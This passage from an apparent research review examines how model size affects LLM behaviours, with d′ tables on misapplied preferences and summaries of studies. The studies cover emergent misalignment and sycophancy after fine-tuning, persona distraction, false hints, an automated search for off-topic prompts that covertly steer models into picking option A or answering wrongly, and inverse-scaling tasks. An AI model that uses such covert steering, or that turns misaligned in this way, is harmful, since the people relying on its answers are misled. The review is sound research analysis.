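| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 87.40% | 74.28% | 0.49 | −0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 235 | 82.85% | 84.62% | −0.07 | −0.98 |
| K-EXAONE | 236 | 86.12% | 60.30% | 0.82 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | over 500 | 87.63% | 61.15% | 0.87 | −0.72 |
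| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not published | 87.93% | 52.99% | 1.10 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | not published | 87.33% | 40.95% | 1.37 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not published | 88.69% | 86.48% | 0.11 | −1.16 |

Llama has ten times as many parameters as Mistral and misapplies preferences much more often, but the two models are equally good at distinguishing cases where a preference applies from cases where it doesn't. Llama misapplies preferences more because it applies them more often overall. GPT-5.2 also misapplies preferences slightly more often than Mistral, but its d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of case, is nearly five times as high.

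Parameter count predicts d′ poorly in this table. K-EXAONE and Qwen3 235B are almost the same size, but their d′ values differ by 0.9. Size is also confounded with reasoning, because the three smallest models are the only ones Yoon and colleagues class as non-reasoning.

These values are rough. The margins that Yoon and colleagues give for their rates translate into about 0.07 either way for Mistral and Llama, so the two models' agreement to two decimals is partly luck. The rates also pool five types of preference, which can make discrimination look weaker than it is. For example, a model might have a d′ of 2 for both nicknames and tone, but a c of −1 for nicknames and 1 for tone. With equal numbers of each, its pooled rates would be 74% and 26%, giving a d′ of only 1.28. Nobody has checked whether the equal-spread assumption behind d′ holds for these models.

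### The selectivity prompt and response bias

Yoon and colleagues' two sentences about selectivity provide a comparison within each model, so differences between families don't matter. For Gemini 3 Pro with these sentences in the prompt,

d′ = z(0.8487) − z(0.1280) = 1.031 + 1.136 = 2.17

With the prompt, d′ rose in all four models that Yoon and colleagues tested. Response bias was therefore not the whole problem, because if it were, the prompt would have changed only c.

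| Model | d′, default → selectivity prompt | The same, if the judge misses 11% of followed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 → 2.17 | 0.8 → 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 → 2.10 | 2.0 → 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.37 → 1.89 | 2.2 → 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.87 → 1.27 | 1.7 → 1.8 |

The last column corrects for the judge model's error rate of about 11% by dividing each rate by 0.89, which assumes that every error was a preference the judge missed. DeepSeek's d′ then hardly changes, as a pure bias account predicts, but Gemini's still more than triples. However, Gemini's result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the judge missed 11.3% of preferences instead of 11%, Gemini's default d′ would be 1.7.

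Unequal spreads could also produce an apparent gain in d′. A moving cut-off alone could explain Gemini's published rates only if its in-scope scores were spread about 12 times as widely as its out-of-scope scores, which is hard to believe. After the correction for the judge, the factor falls to about three. Unequal spreads and judge error together could therefore make the pure bias account fit the data, though the explanation would be somewhat implausible.

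A simpler explanation is that the prompt makes the model use information about the recipient that it would otherwise mostly leave unused. If so, the fault is more than a badly placed cut-off. Jang and colleagues' finding that discrimination stayed nearly constant is compatible with this explanation, because both of the prompts they compared asked the model to decide about each preference. An ordinary writing prompt does not ask for those decisions.

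### Emergent misalignment by size

Fine-tuning experiments allow researchers to give models of different sizes the same training. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers fine-tuned eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets, using the same settings throughout. They tested for misbehaviour on prompts from outside the training domain. To compare models that started from different rates, they divided each rise by the room left for it:

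(rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A rise from 0% to 50% and a rise from 60% to 80% both score 0.5.

The scores showed no clear relation to size. In the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.236 and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.197. In Gemma 3, the models with 4 and 12 billion parameters scored 0.217 and 0.220. A 14-billion-parameter model had the highest score, 0.565, and Llama-3.3 70B came second with 0.306.

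The two Gemma 3 models still differed in which behaviors changed. Sycophancy barely rose in the smaller model (0.005) but scored 0.116 in the larger, while hallucination rose more in the smaller. The small difference in Qwen3 is hard to interpret because fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers by 27 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 13 in the larger one, and the scores exclude incoherent answers. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

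Identical settings may also train some models less than others. Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual architecture, scored 0.001. The researchers suggest that it appeared immune because the small set of added parameters they trained altered the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o and 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code. The models then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the completions. The gap in ratings between the insecure-code and secure-code versions correlated strongly with parameter count (0.67). Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap in both training runs. After training on reckless medical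 advice, the correlation with size was 0.90.

The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different ranges of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models above 200 billion parameters, and the other study included none that large. Schreiber and Goldstein's measure of size is also debatable. They count all of Qwen3-235B's parameters, although the model uses only 22 billion for each token, and they rely on an outside estimate for GPT-4o.

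Larger models may also have spent longer training after they had learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every open model for about 40 steps and saved copies along the way. On average, the last copy without significant misalignment had already learned 93% of the coding task. That copy came at step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and at step 28 for Llama-3.1-70B, in the one run where Llama became misaligned. DeepSeek therefore had about 32 more steps to become misaligned, and Llama about 12. But the equally large base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 remained safe until step 36, so size can't be the only factor.

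Learning rates also matter, and Schreiber and Goldstein set a different one for each model. When they lowered GPT-4o's learning rate, the alignment gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. A better test of the effect of size would compare models once each has learned the same share of the task.

Even comparisons of the same two models give different results. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen3 models on bad medical advice. The 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model at most 9%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the smaller model was slightly more affected on average.

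### Irrelevant details about a persona

Users often give a model a persona, such as an expert in mathematics. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested whether adding irrelevant details such as "Your favorite color is green" changes a model's accuracy. They used 27 tasks with objectively correct answers and nine models, three sizes from each of three families. This is one of the better designs for studying size, because the largest model in each family is at least 13 times as large as the smallest.

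Model size had no significant effect on robustness to irrelevant details, such as names and colours, after controlling for model family and task. Some of these details lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Names or colours had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models, was at the top of that range for colours.

The measure takes the worst result among 12 names or 6 colours, so it overstates how much a typical name or colour lowers the score. Even if names made no difference, the lowest of 12 noisy scores would usually be below the score without a name. This bias affects models of every size, so it is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement with scale.

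Larger models benefited more from relevant details, such as expertise tailored to each question. Adherence seems to have improved with size while resistance to irrelevant details did not. One would expect this if larger models respond more strongly to everything in the prompt.

The researchers then tried three remedies. The first was an instruction that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of the answer. The second had the model answer without the persona and then revise its answer with the persona in mind. The third combined the two. The remedies reduced the harm from irrelevant details in the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but increased it in the smaller models.

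This supports a weaker version of the capacity hypothesis, in which large models are distracted as easily as small ones but can make better use of a statement of scope. Stephan and colleagues also tried and failed to make Mistral-7B reason about relevance, which fits this version. However, small models may perform poorly on any longer prompt or any request to revise an answer. Testing the same remedies without a persona would have shown how much of the harm came from the remedies themselves.

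### Misleading hints

In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) compared a small and a large model from each of four families. They added a false hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "the correct answer is A" when the answer was B. In every family, the larger model lost a smaller share of its original accuracy on average.

Two checks tested whether the larger models were merely ignoring the prompt. When told to choose a wrong answer deliberately, the larger model followed the instruction better in every family except Gemma. With truthful hints, all the models scored nearly 100%, so none was ignoring hints completely, but the scores were too close to the maximum to compare sizes.

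The larger models may resist false hints only because they know more answers. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and when they don't know an answer, they follow the hint if there is one and guess otherwise. The small model knows half the answers and the large one knows 80%. False hints lower the small model's accuracy from 62.5% to 50%, a relative loss of 20%, and the large model's from 85% to 80%, a relative loss of about 6%, even though the two are equally good at judging when to trust a hint. The larger models' advantage may therefore not extend to stored preferences or the discount line, where knowing more facts doesn't help a model decide whether the instruction applies.

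### Steering with unrelated prompts

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) looked for prompts that influence a model without mentioning the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates, and a filter rejected any that contained task-related words. The researchers kept the five that worked best and had the language model write 24 variations on them, repeating this for three rounds.

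The steering effect reportedly seems to grow with model size in the Qwen family, but only two Qwen models were tested as targets, with 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. The evidence is strongest for prompts meant to make the model choose option A. With these prompts, the small model chose A 59% to 83% of the time on three benchmarks, and the large model did so at least 98.9% of the time. A plain instruction to always pick the first answer worked only about 90% of the time on the large model.

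The results for other targets are mixed. With the unrelated prompts, 75% of the small model's arithmetic answers were even numbers, compared with 69% of the large model's. The rates were 28% and 18% for numbers below 10, and 14% and 15% for prime numbers. A direct instruction raised the large model's rate of prime numbers to 66%.

The comparison also depends on how often each model would show the behaviour without steering. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the small model answered 34% of questions wrongly with an ordinary request to reason step by step and 64% with the unrelated prompts. The large model's error rate rose much more, from 4% to 81%. On the harder GPQA benchmark, the small model had the larger rise, from 64% to 81%, while the large model's error rate rose only from 67% to 72%.

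The successful prompts had some connection to their targets. The researchers asked for prompts about being first to make models choose option A, and for prompts with themes of misdirection to make them answer incorrectly. Prompts made mostly of gibberish got the large model to choose A on GPQA only 57% of the time, compared with 99.7% for meaningful ones. The effect on option A therefore looks like the association behind semantic leakage, which Liu and Chu found to be stronger in larger models. The 27-billion-parameter model wrote all the prompts in these tests, so they may have been especially effective on that model.

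### Inverse scaling

In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize invited the public to submit tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the 11 winners among the 99 submissions. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues measured scale in that paper by training compute, so their results reflect the amount of training data as well as parameter count.

Several of the winning tasks test whether a model follows a habit even when the prompt rules it out. In one, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and larger models more often answered 3. In another, the model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and larger models more often wrote "fonder". McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Training models to follow instructions did not always help, and it made the trend worse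 in two series of models on a task that required them to repeat sentences without correcting the mistakes in them.

A similar trend appears with shortcuts in prompt examples, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer. For instance, every complaint in the shop's examples might be about a kettle. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that larger models were more likely to use such shortcuts, and that models could pick one up from a single example. Small models may avoid the mistake because they fail to notice the pattern.

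McKenzie and colleagues use the same idea to explain some of the winning tasks. A small model can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task and is consistently wrong, and a large enough model does the real one. For example, when asked what a beagle is not, a medium-sized model chooses "dog" because it recognises the category but misses the "not". Spillover could change with scale in the same way if a model learns to apply a rule before it learns when not to apply it.

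Later models reversed some of the trends but not others. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a logic task that most of the larger models before it had failed, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model at changing the endings of famous phrases. In a task that required models to ignore commands hidden in a text, performance first improved with scale and then got worse, as models became better at following instructions of any kind. Because trends can reverse like this, comparisons of only two sizes, such as those by Samsami et al. and Batorski et al., can't show what an even larger model would do.
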